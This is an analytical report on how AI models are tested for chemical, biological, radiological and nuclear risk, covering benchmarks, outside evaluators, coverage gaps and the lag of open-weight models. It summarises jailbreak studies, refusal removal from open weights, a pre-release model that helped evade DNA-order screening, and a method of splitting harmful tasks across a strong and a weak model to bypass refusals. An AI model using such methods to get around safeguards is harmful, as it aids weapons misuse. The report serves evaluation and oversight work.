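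The amount of detail also varied. In July, the Future of Life Institute counted 36 pages on severe risks, including cyberattacks, in Anthropic's card. OpenAI's had 16, Google DeepMind's eight and Meta's one. DeepSeek's 22-page report on R1 did not cover safety evaluations.

Even the more detailed reports left out a lot. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three of these reports, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against STREAM, which McCaslin had helped to write as a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have followed it. For most tests, two of the researchers independently judged whether the report met each criterion. All three researchers then settled any disagreements and sent the results to the companies for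 comment.

Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one company, another eight were met only in part, and the remaining seven were not met by any company. For instance, no company published an example question or said what result would prove its conclusion wrong. Even counting partly met criteria, Google DeepMind met at most five of 19 applicable criteria for any single benchmark, and Anthropic met at most 11 of 23. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one o3 test and eight of 22 for another. These scores measure reporting, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the test was bad.

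Missing details can change what a result seems to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later used a harder format in which the model must pick every correct answer. In that format, o3 outscored o1, 44% to 35%.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts. The model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is the only one of about a dozen benchmarks in the three reports that includes chemistry.

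### What has changed since

Some of the tests have become harder, partly because models were scoring too well on the old ones. In June 2025, Ho and Berg considered two of the three most common benchmarks largely saturated, meaning models scored too close to the top for the results to be very informative. The exception was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures the ability to solve problems in laboratory work. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. By late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra was scoring about 61%, according to SecureBio.

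When Ho and Berg wrote, no developer's published evaluations included a trial in a physical laboratory. The trial by Hong and colleagues has since partly filled that gap, but only for biology.

Companies have also become more definite about what their models can do. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, but it judged that Mythos 5.1 could.

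OpenAI and Anthropic still publish much more about biology than about the other hazards. Anthropic's change from "CBRN" to "CB" makes its label more accurate but adds no evidence on radiological or nuclear risk.

### Why biology gets most of the attention

Developers worry about biological attacks because an infectious pathogen can spread and do great harm far beyond the place where someone releases it. The damage from a chemical or radiological weapon depends more on how much material the attacker has. A nuclear weapon could kill a huge number of people, but building one takes materials that governments guard closely, and a chatbot's advice does little to help someone get them.

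Biology also has the most ready-made tests. The three benchmarks that Ho and Berg found most often were VCT, parts of LAB-Bench and parts of WMDP. The first two are entirely about biology, and WMDP has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. None of the three covers radiological or nuclear weapons. Biology has more tests partly because developers reuse some that were made for other purposes. Researchers created LAB-Bench to find out whether models could be useful assistants in biology research, and developers later used it to look for dangerous capabilities.

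Convenient tests are not always relevant. LAB-Bench includes a task in which models look for errors that its creators inserted into published laboratory protocols, but Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. They also thought many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz. VCT seemed more informative to them because it tests practical knowledge that is hard to find online.

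Secrecy is a particular problem for nuclear tests because US law classifies much of the information about designing nuclear weapons by default. A company can't hire physicists to write a realistic exam and then publish the questions, and without access to classified information, it may not even be able to tell whether a model's answer is right. Serious nuclear testing therefore probably needs a government partner, and the public may never see the results. This makes missing nuclear results in a system card harder to interpret than missing chemical results, since developers could use public questions to test for chemical risk.

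Ho and Berg suggest running the most thorough studies, such as laboratory trials, at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, because running them for every release could be too expensive. A company that can afford only one such study will probably use it to test for biological risk.

These are good reasons to test biology first, but they don't justify testing only biology, since Gupta and colleagues found radiological uplift. The current approach is also somewhat circular, because biology has the most tests and so produces the most evidence of risk, which encourages developers to commission more biology tests.

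Even a short automated screen could cover all four hazards, if a government helped with the nuclear part. The results could show the developer which hazards need the more expensive tests.

### Why Apertus 1.5's developers left out two hazards

The developers of Apertus 1.5 explained why they left hazards out of their testing, which makes their decision easier to assess than most. Apertus is a family of models from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the supercomputing centre CSCS. The team publishes its training data and code as well as the weights. Version 1.5, from October 2026, comes in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

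The team trained the larger model on about 17 trillion tokens, including those used to train the previous version. By the usual estimate, this took about 7.1 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold, but the team tested for dangerous capabilities anyway.

Because users can remove the models' refusals, Xu and colleagues tested each release candidate alongside a version they had altered to stop it refusing. They tested in English, German, French and Italian, and in Serbian as a language with fewer resources for AI training. In several conversations with the unaltered models, testers pretended to have an innocent interest in the subject. The team's safety lead then recommended whether to release the models.

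For CBRN and explosive weapons, the team imagined a moderately sophisticated attacker who asks the model how to make a weapon at home. It left out biological weapons because producing and maintaining them requires specialised equipment. It left out nuclear weapons because the components are hard to obtain, assemble and package for delivery. Xu and colleagues accept that such tests are important for frontier models but say they are "not a primary concern" for a medium-sized open-weight model like Apertus.

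For the remaining weapons, the altered models gave instructions that looked realistic. None of the instructions the team examined contained enough information to build a weapon at home or added anything to what was already on the web. The unaltered models refused less often in Serbian, but the team still judged them safe to release. The team did not publish its detailed criteria because they could help an attacker, but it offers the full review on request.

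A summary table at the end of the report omits the two exclusions. It labels risks as fully evaluated, partially evaluated or not evaluated, and lists CBRN as "Evaluated". Xu and colleagues labelled specialised advice "Partially evaluated" because they had tested health advice but not financial or legal advice, and the same label would have suited CBRN. The team also gave early access to Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government laboratory, to evaluate CBRN capabilities. Spiez may have covered the missing hazards, but the team's account of its CBRN results includes no findings from the laboratory.

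The argument about biological equipment assumes that the attacker works at home. But a student or technician may use a well-equipped laboratory every day, and Ho and Berg note that quite a lot of people could already have access to the necessary infrastructure. The argument also applies equally to models of any size. If a lack of equipment made biological tests unnecessary for Apertus, it would make them unnecessary for frontier models too, yet the team says that these tests are important for frontier models.

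The stronger argument, and a plausible one, is that Apertus isn't capable enough to help much. The larger model scored 56.7% on WMDP, almost the same as the 57.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, an older model whose weights were already public. Ho and Berg consider poor benchmark results a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, but find high scores hard to interpret.

Xu and colleagues report one overall WMDP score for each model and no separate score for biology. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 53.5%, only 3.2 percentage points below a version almost nine times as large, so size alone is not enough to predict the score.

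Leaving out nuclear weapons is easier to justify. Even perfect instructions wouldn't give someone at home the necessary materials, and a realistic test would probably require classified knowledge. A university team can reasonably leave this testing to a government.

Biological testing would have been much easier to add. The team already had versions of the models that didn't refuse, and it could have run LAB-Bench or VCT on them. Many VCT questions include images, which Apertus 1.5 can interpret, unlike the previous version. Low scores would have supported the team's claim that the models were too weak to be a concern, and high scores would have been a reason to ask specialists to look more closely before release. The testing would have been worth the modest effort, because the team can't take the weights back. Releasing the models was probably still reasonable, because the larger one's WMDP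 score was similar to that of a model anyone could already download.

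## Which models governments and independent groups test

Spiez Laboratory could examine Apertus 1.5 early because the developers gave it access. Now that the weights are public, any laboratory can run its own tests without asking. For a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, an outside group has to use the product as customers do or persuade OpenAI to give it more access. Access affects which models outsiders test and how much they can find out.

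### How outsiders get access

The simplest way to test a model is through a public interface. Most developers sell access through an API, which lets a program send questions and collect answers automatically. A small team can use APIs to put the same questions to ten companies' models without asking permission.

The main problem for testers is that models refuse to answer. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the non-profit SaferAI tried to run a cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7, but the model refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish. SecureBio had a similar problem in biology when it compared an unreleased model with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4. Those two models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on the affected benchmarks.

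SecureBio leaves refused questions out of a model's score. If a model answers 40 out of 100 questions and gets 24 right, its score is 60%. That is a better estimate of what the model knows than 24% would be, but the 40 questions it answered may be easier or harder than the 60 it refused, so the score becomes less informative as the model refuses more questions.

An agreement with the developer can largely solve this problem. CAISI measured the capabilities of three closed models (Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5) in versions that ordinary customers can't get, with system-level safeguards switched off. The models could still refuse requests because they had been trained to. OpenAI went further with GPT-6.2 Astra by also giving SecureBio a version without model-level biological safeguards.

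Under the EU's code of practice, signatories should offer outside evaluators even deeper access. The examples in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) include a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while working on an answer, and its gradients, which show how small changes to the weights would change the output. Such access could help an evaluator tell whether a model lacks an ability or has it but isn't showing it.

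But the developer decides who gets this access, to which versions and for how long. SecureBio first received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. Eighteen days is enough for benchmarks and some expert questioning, but not for a laboratory trial like the eight-week one by Hong and colleagues.

An evaluator that depends on developers for access may also hesitate to criticise them. SecureBio has rules to limit this conflict of interest. It discloses which model versions it could use, and it has to state in its public report if its access was inadequate. It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but it never accepts funding that depends on the results. These rules are sensible, but a developer that dislikes a report could still choose another evaluator next time.

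An outsider who can download the weights avoids this dependence. When CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, Z.ai could not see or filter the questions. The main disadvantage is the hardware needed. GLM-5.2 is far too large for an ordinary computer, with about 750 billion parameters according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

Someone who hosts a model can also set it up badly and get misleadingly low scores. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2, with each weight stored less precisely, because Z.ai seemed to be serving the same version to its customers. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results to check that neither the compression nor the setup had lowered the model's scores much.

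Evaluators who rely on downloading a model's weights usually start testing after its release. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment on July 8. If CAISI had found something alarming, it could have warned people, but nobody could have recalled the weights.

### What CAISI measured in GLM-5.2

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's capability in cyber, but in biology it tested how readily the model would answer sensitive questions. One of the cyber benchmarks, ExploitBench, gives the model a web browser component with a known security flaw and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack. The biology benchmark uses a private set of questions and, according to CAISI, "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy."

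Automated graders judged whether each biology answer fully complied with the request, and CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the answer contained. Neither measure depends on the answer being correct, so a model that invented a detailed procedure could score higher than one that gave a short, accurate reply.

GLM-5.2 answered the sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI also tried publicly available jailbreaks, but these often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so getting past a refusal doesn't necessarily produce useful information.

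The American models had their filters on for this part of the assessment, while GLM-5.2 ran with no filters, as it would for someone who downloaded it. The comparison fairly reflects what users of each model would encounter, but some of the difference may come from the filters, so the results don't show how much better the American companies trained their models to refuse.

When a model's weights are public, its refusals matter less than its capability, because they offer little protection against anyone prepared to remove them. CAISI points out that its tests show only how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts alone. CAISI's biology results don't show how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon if it never refused. If it could help only a little, whether it refuses would matter much less.

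The assessment does not test for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons risk. CAISI ran two general science benchmarks that include biology and chemistry, but they consist of olympiad problems and graduate-level exam questions, and CAISI gives one combined score for each. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a similar scope, covering cyber, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics.

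CAISI chose its comparison models to show how GLM-5.2 ranked against the leading American and Chinese systems. This works for tracking competition between the two countries, but it leaves out European models such as Apertus and smaller, more specialised models that might be unusually good at one dangerous task.

### Kimi K3 and the emphasis on cyber

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI jointly tested another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only cyber capabilities.

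On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in CAISI's assessment, so small differences between reports don't mean much. The institutes also used a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, on which an attack takes 32 steps and, they estimate, would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. The simulation has no active defenders, so success in it doesn't show that a model could attack a well-protected company.

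Even within cyber, UK AISI and CAISI ran only selected evaluations because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. They had to estimate its overall cyber capability from the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, while the estimates for the other models are based on more tasks and a wider range of skills.

Other outside tests have also concentrated on cyber. Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and used three sets of tests, all about hacking. One exception is *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a small audit that includes questions on dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses). It compared Moonshot's hosted service, which had a filter, with the published weights run without a filter on another company's servers.

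Comparing the two setups could have helped measure how much protection the filter provides, but Agarwal also turned the model's step-by-step reasoning on in the first setup and off in the second. Any difference in the answers could be due to either the filter or the reasoning.

Several things could explain governments' interest in cyber risk. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began tracking it in 2023. Cyber tests are also easier to score, because a computer can check whether an attack worked, and governments can publish the results without revealing much about weapons. Official programmes may reinforce this interest. The Next Web describes a voluntary White House framework for cyber risk reviews that covers certain closed frontier models but reportedly not yet open-weight ones.

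### How far open-weight models are behind

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. To measure this gap, AISI finds an earlier closed model that performs about as well as the open-weight model and counts the months between their release dates.

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out. It left Kimi K3 for later because the weights were not yet public. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems suitable for a data analyst to ones that need more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity. It also tested the models on simulated networks, including The Last Ones.

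On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model when it was released. DeepSeek was therefore probably more than seven months behind on that test.

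The gap has narrowed since 2025, when AISI measured it at six to ten months. AISI thinks it may slightly underestimate the open-weight models' abilities, because it didn't tune its setup to get the best performance from them. It also warns that the estimate can't be used to predict how soon open-weight models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

It would be tempting to conclude that an open-weight model will match today's closed models on biological weapons in four to seven months. AISI explicitly rules out that kind of inference, since it tested only cyber. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 show how much the gap can vary between subjects:

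| Benchmark | Subject | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Cyberattacks | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology | 74.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but was within five percentage points of it on both science benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8. These results show that the gap between models in one subject is a poor guide to the gap in another. They don't prove that the gap is smaller for biological weapons, because scores on GPQA Diamond are too close to the maximum for models to differ much, and neither science benchmark tests the practical knowledge that someone would need in a laboratory.

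How developers train models could also make the gaps differ. A computer can test code in seconds, so a developer can give a model huge numbers of programming tasks and reward it for working solutions, whereas checking a laboratory procedure can take weeks. A developer could also remove hazardous biology from the training data while keeping the data that makes the model good at software. Two open-weight models with equal cyber scores might then have very different abilities in biology.

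Even within biology, the gap between open and closed models will depend on the test, because a model can score higher than another on one test and lower on the next. For example, SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on the Virology Capabilities Test, but lower on a test of molecular biology and on another of highly specialised biological knowledge.

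To estimate the gap for biology, someone would have to run the same capability tests on open-weight models and a series of older closed ones, with filters off for all of them. SaferAI seems to have done something similar for GLM-5.2. The Next Web reports that SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks. This finding is more relevant to CBRN risk than AISI's figure, but "a few months" is a rough estimate for one open-weight model, and it doesn't cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

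### Tests that governments may not have published

Governments may have done CBRN tests without telling the public. AISI tested open-weight models in 2025 but kept the work internal, and gave the main result only in its 2026 analysis. It may also have kept biological or chemical tests internal.

Secrecy is easier to justify for CBRN than for most subjects, because announcing which downloadable model was best at helping with a biological weapon would help an attacker choose one. The lack of a public report on Kimi K3 and chemical weapons, for example, is only weak evidence that no government has tested it for that risk.

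Private results can help the government that has them and any developer it tells, but not a hospital choosing a model or a company that wants to know whether the next release is riskier than the last. A government could publish the model's name and version, the hazard tested and the date of the test without giving the result. Others could then see where testing was still missing. The risk would be small, although an attacker might learn something from a sudden increase in testing of one model.

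### Independent tests of CBRN risk

SaferAI's evaluation compared GLM-5.2 with leading closed models and covered both biology and cyber. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. This appears to conflict with CAISI's finding that the model refused most malicious cyber requests.

The wording of the tasks probably explains this. CAISI made the malicious purpose of those cyber requests obvious. When it gave GLM-5.2 the technical work of developing an attack, the model never refused. Dual-use biology tasks can also look like ordinary research, so a model trained to recognise openly harmful requests may not refuse them. An attacker would presumably prefer to word requests so that they look innocent.

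SaferAI could not complete its cyber tests on Claude Opus 4.7 because of refusals, so the model with the most effective safeguards in the comparison has the least complete evidence about its capabilities. The refusals are reassuring about the hosted product, but the missing results would be a problem for anyone trying to work out what the model could do if its weights were stolen.

SecureBio avoided this problem with GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI supplied several versions of the model. SecureBio ran written tests, gave the model longer tasks to complete as an agent, checked which requests it refused and had virologists question it directly. One agent task was to reproduce published AI tools for biology from the papers that describe them. The version without biological safeguards achieved 78% to 107% of the published performance.

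GPT-6.2 Astra outperformed human experts on written tests in virology and other subjects, but SecureBio found no clear jump from earlier models. It considered a finding about safeguards more important. One of SecureBio's agent tasks tests whether a model will help someone evade the screening that companies making DNA to order use to catch dangerous sequences. With the system-level filters off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio received refused only 2.1%.

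SecureBio reported this to OpenAI before release, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the filters off. Customers' requests would probably have been blocked anyway, because all the versions with full safeguards refused every request. But the trained refusals matter if someone gets around the filters or if OpenAI switches them off for a trusted customer. Unlike SecureBio's finding, CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 readily answered sensitive biology questions came three weeks after anyone could download the model.

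SecureBio's report is narrow in other ways. It assesses only one company's new model, because that company provided access, and covers only biology, SecureBio's speciality. Its charts include some other companies' models for comparison, but SecureBio didn't have the same range of versions for all of them.

The company Enkrypt AI tested many models for all four hazards, but in less depth. In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) sent requests for dangerous information to ten commercial models through their APIs. They wrote 200 requests, 50 for each hazard, and took another 180 from an existing benchmark called FORTRESS, which also covers explosives. They made each request once in plain form and once with each of two kinds of jailbreak, for a total of 1,140 requests per model and 11,400 responses.

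Two people judged whether each response was safe, with a further review when they disagreed. For the 200 requests that Kumar and colleagues wrote, the median success rate across the models was 33.8% for plain requests and 86.0% for the more effective jailbreak. The median rates for each hazard were:

| Hazard | Requests that got an unsafe answer |
|---|---|
| Chemical | 71.3% |
| Biological | 65.7% |
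| Radiological | 58.2% |
| Nuclear | 55.1% |

These figures help correct the usual focus on biology, because the models gave unsafe answers about chemical weapons even more often. Like CAISI's biology benchmark, the study measured willingness to answer, so it doesn't show that the models are most capable in chemistry. A response could count as unsafe even if it wouldn't have helped an attacker.

Depending on the type of attack, Claude Opus 4 gave unsafe answers to 2–28% of requests and Mistral Small to 89–96%. Kumar and colleagues infer that many safeguards work by superficial pattern matching. They may be right, but they tested through APIs and couldn't see whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. All the authors work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. They kept most of their requests private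 to prevent misuse, which is reasonable but makes the results harder to check.

Kumar and colleagues chose ten leading commercial models with APIs, which let them test all ten the same way. At least one, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, has public weights. It gave unsafe answers to 17% of plain requests and 86% of those with the stronger jailbreak. A downloaded copy with its refusals removed would probably give unsafe answers even more often, but the team could not check this because they tested only through APIs.

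Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested a more even mix of open-weight and closed models. The first version of its assessment, in July 2025, covered seven kinds of risk, including biological and chemical risks. In some tests, models had to find mistakes in laboratory protocols. Others measured what models knew about hazardous biology and chemistry, and whether they refused to provide that knowledge.

The February 2026 update of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 models, seven with public weights and six closed. The researchers wanted sizes from 27 billion to a trillion parameters and a mix of older and newer versions and of standard and reasoning models. They excluded models released after January 31, 2026, when the evaluation period ended. The selection includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GLM-4.7 and an earlier Kimi model.

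Liu and colleagues updated only five of the original seven areas: cyberattacks, manipulation, deception, AI research and self-replication. They did not update biology or chemistry, although this set of models would have been good for comparing those risks. A newer edition of an assessment can therefore cover less CBRN risk than the one before it, even when it includes newer models.

Liu and colleagues write that their selection includes models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families, but none of the 13 models in their table belongs to these families. The sentence may be left over from the paper's first version. Anyone who relied on it would wrongly think that this version includes tests of these three major families of open-weight models.

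## The models left untested and what their absence does to the conclusions

Liu and colleagues tested 13 models, a respectable number, but their results do not necessarily apply to AI models in general. The models most often left untested are derivatives of other models, small models, models released after testing ended, models from little-known developers, specialised biological models and models that a company uses only internally.

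### Derivative models and small models

People make derivative models by fine-tuning an existing model, merging it with another, compressing it to run on cheaper hardware or training a second model to imitate its answers (distillation). In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues reported that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models. Most of these are probably derivatives, because few organisations can afford to train a large language model from scratch. Testing 1,000 of the hosted models would have covered less than 0.5% of the total.

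Whether the original model's test results are informative about a derivative depends on what changed. Compression seldom makes a model more capable, so the original's score is probably an upper limit for a compressed copy. But fine-tuning on scientific papers could improve the abilities that a CBRN test measures. People who fine-tune a model rarely have a legal duty to test the result, and the original developer may not know that the new model exists.

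Testers tend to leave out small models because they expect them to be weak. Liu and colleagues, for example, chose models with at least 27 billion parameters. That is a sensible way to save money, but size is only a rough guide to ability, as the similar scores of the two Apertus 1.5 models showed. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were about 400 times as large as others. They still treat size as a useful proxy, though no longer a perfect one.

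### Later releases and little-known developers

Every study has a closing date. For Liu and colleagues it fell in January 2026, so their results can't cover GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

One solution is to keep adding models to the same set of tests. SecureBio does this with a public dashboard that covers more than three years of models from nine companies. It runs each test the same way every time, so a new model's scores are comparable with older ones. But nine companies is a small part of the field, and the 2025 survey by Ho and Berg covered eight. Developers outside these groups aren't listed at all, so readers can't see that their models are missing.

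Little-known developers may also have less reason to look for dangerous abilities. Özcan and colleagues note that the developers of the ten most downloaded models had very different aims. One small model seemed designed to balance cost and performance, while another came from a company openly trying to build artificial general intelligence. A company that sees its product as a cheap chatbot may never consider testing it for CBRN risk, and often the model will be too weak to pose a serious risk.

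### Specialised biological models

Some AI models process biological sequences much as language models process text. Researchers use these biological models to predict a protein's shape, design a new enzyme or estimate the effect of a genetic mutation. Most can't hold a conversation, so a tester can't just ask them a list of questions.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, the largest recent survey, found 1,196 models released since September 2024, including some general-purpose language models. Only 2.5% had a documented risk assessment, and 2.3%, or about 28 models, reported a test of whether the model could do something dangerous. About 19 of those 28 (68%) were leading language models such as GPT-5.2. Of the other 1,100 or more models, roughly nine reported such a test. One of them is probably Evo 2, a genome model that Epoch AI singles out for its risk practices.

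The true share could be higher. Epoch AI used a language model to extract most of the information from published papers, and researchers fully reviewed only the 72 most notable models, so the data may omit some tests. Developers may also have run tests they didn't mention. Even if the true share were three times as high, it would be under 3%.

Many of these models don't need a dangerous-capability test, because they do narrow work that would be of little use to an attacker. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to find the ones that matter most. They found 1,131 tools from 76 countries, shortlisted 367 that might have leading capabilities, and assessed 57 of those for their potential for misuse, their maturity and how easily people could get them.

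RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 tools were rated "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. According to Zakaria, more than 60% of the Red tools were open source, so at least eight of them probably can't be withdrawn from circulation.

A Red rating is a reason to test a tool but doesn't replace testing, so Zakaria recommends urgent evaluations and red-teaming of the priority tools. The ratings will also go out of date quickly, since most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND plans to track new tools continuously, using software for a first screening and experts to review the results.

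The usual ways of selecting models for testing work badly for biological tools. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* notes that a fairly large number of research groups in different countries produce these tools, while only a handful of companies produce the leading language models. It also questions whether training compute is a good guide to a biological tool's risk. Epoch AI's figures support that doubt. The training compute that developers reported ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ operations, so even the largest of these models used a tenth of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption of systemic risk.

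Safeguards are about as rare as tests. Epoch AI found them in 1.4% of the models that were not leading language models. An earlier survey by Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, found them in under 3% of more than 360 biological models, though the most capable ones tended to have more safeguards. A simple percentage may therefore understate the safeguards on the models of greatest concern.

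### Models used only inside a company

Universities produce most of the biological models that Epoch AI could find, but Epoch AI knows little about the models that drug and biotechnology companies build for themselves. These companies have private experimental data, so their models could be better than the published ones, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

Language models have a similar gap between what exists and what the public can use. In one pre-release evaluation, SecureBio found that an unreleased version of the model scored higher on the Virology Capabilities Test than every other model it had tested. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that some companies are slowing public access to AI agents that use biological tools.

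A study of what the public can do today can reasonably leave out internal models. They matter more for other questions, because an employee might misuse one, a thief might copy its weights, and the company may sell it or publish it next year. Outside testers can't fix this gap by themselves. They need the company's permission to test an internal model and may not know it exists.

### Three measures of coverage

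A team that reports testing five models could have good or poor coverage. Suppose it tests five of the 20 available open-weight models for biological risk, and those five account for 8 million of the 20 models' 10 million total downloads.

| Measure | How to work it out | Result | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage by count | Models tested ÷ models available | 5 ÷ 20 = 25% | Seeing how much of the field nobody has examined |
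| Coverage by use | Use of tested models ÷ use of all models | 8 million ÷ 10 million = 80% | Harm from ordinary use |
| Coverage of the most capable model | Check whether the tests included it | Yes or no | Deliberate misuse |

The team could truthfully advertise 80% coverage. If the concern were bad medical advice, that would be the right figure, because the harm depends on how many people ask. (Downloads are a crude measure of use, as one person may download a model and never run it, while another offers it to a million customers.)

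For biological weapons, it matters more whether the five include the model that is best at biology. If the team picked five of the 20 models at random, it would have a 25% chance of including that model and about a 60% chance of including at least one of the top three. On average, the best of the five would rank between third and fourth out of the 20. To have a 90% chance of including the best model, the team would need to test 18.

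Picking the most popular models instead could make the odds better or worse. Popular models are often capable, but a model that few people download might be unusually good at biology because its developer trained it for that.

The answer also depends on the hazard, since the model that is best at biology may not be the best at chemistry. And nobody knows for certain which model is the most capable until someone has tested them all.

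The Global Risk Index covers 57 tools, only 5% of the 1,131 that the researchers found. But the chance that the 57 include the most worrying tool is probably far higher than 5%, because the researchers were looking for leading tools and chose them to span different tasks and abilities relevant to misuse.

### Why the average is misleading

Someone who wants to misuse a model can choose which one to use, so they care about the highest score rather than the average. Suppose that 19 of the 20 models score 30% on a biology test and the other scores 60%. A team that happened to miss the strongest model would report an average of 30%, close to the true average of 31.5%. But it would also report a highest score of 30%, which is half the true figure.

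The danger from deliberate misuse depends mainly on the most capable model, and adding another model to the list can raise that maximum but can't lower it. Missing models therefore affect some conclusions much more than others. If a team tests five of 20 models and finds a dangerous one, that finding holds whatever the other 15 can do, but if it finds none, any of the other 15 could still be dangerous.

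This assumes that the attacker chooses well, and many wouldn't. Someone acting alone may use whichever chatbot they already have, or may not own the hardware to run the strongest open-weight model. Coverage by use is more informative about such attackers. The assumption fits a well-funded group better, because it could try several models and keep the best.

### Several models used together

Even testing all 20 models would leave a gap if the team tested them one at a time. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, using harmful tasks unrelated to CBRN weapons. They reasoned that a harmful task often has a difficult part that looks innocent and an easy part that looks harmful. A strong model will do the first part without breaking its rules, and a weaker model with fewer restrictions can do the second.

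In one experiment, Jones and colleagues tried to use AI models to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus refused, and Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, usually wasn't good enough. Each succeeded on about 3% of the tasks or fewer when used alone, but together they succeeded on 43%. Splitting the task into parts and giving them all to the same model made little difference for either one, so the gain came from combining the two models.

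The models in the coding experiment are old now, and GPT-4 graded the answers instead of security experts. Laboratory work may be harder to divide up than code. But the same reasoning applies to any subject, so judging weaker models only by their own test scores understates their importance. In the experiment, the more capable weak models generally did better when paired with a strong one.

Testing models in combination also requires many more tests. Twenty models form 190 pairs. A team that tested every pair among its five models would cover ten of those, or about 5%, not counting groups of three or more.

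In biology, developers worry most about a language model operating a specialised biological tool. These tools are usually hard to use, because someone has to choose the right one, prepare the data and interpret the output. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns that the two together may have capabilities that aren't apparent when either is tested alone, and recommends testing them in combination.

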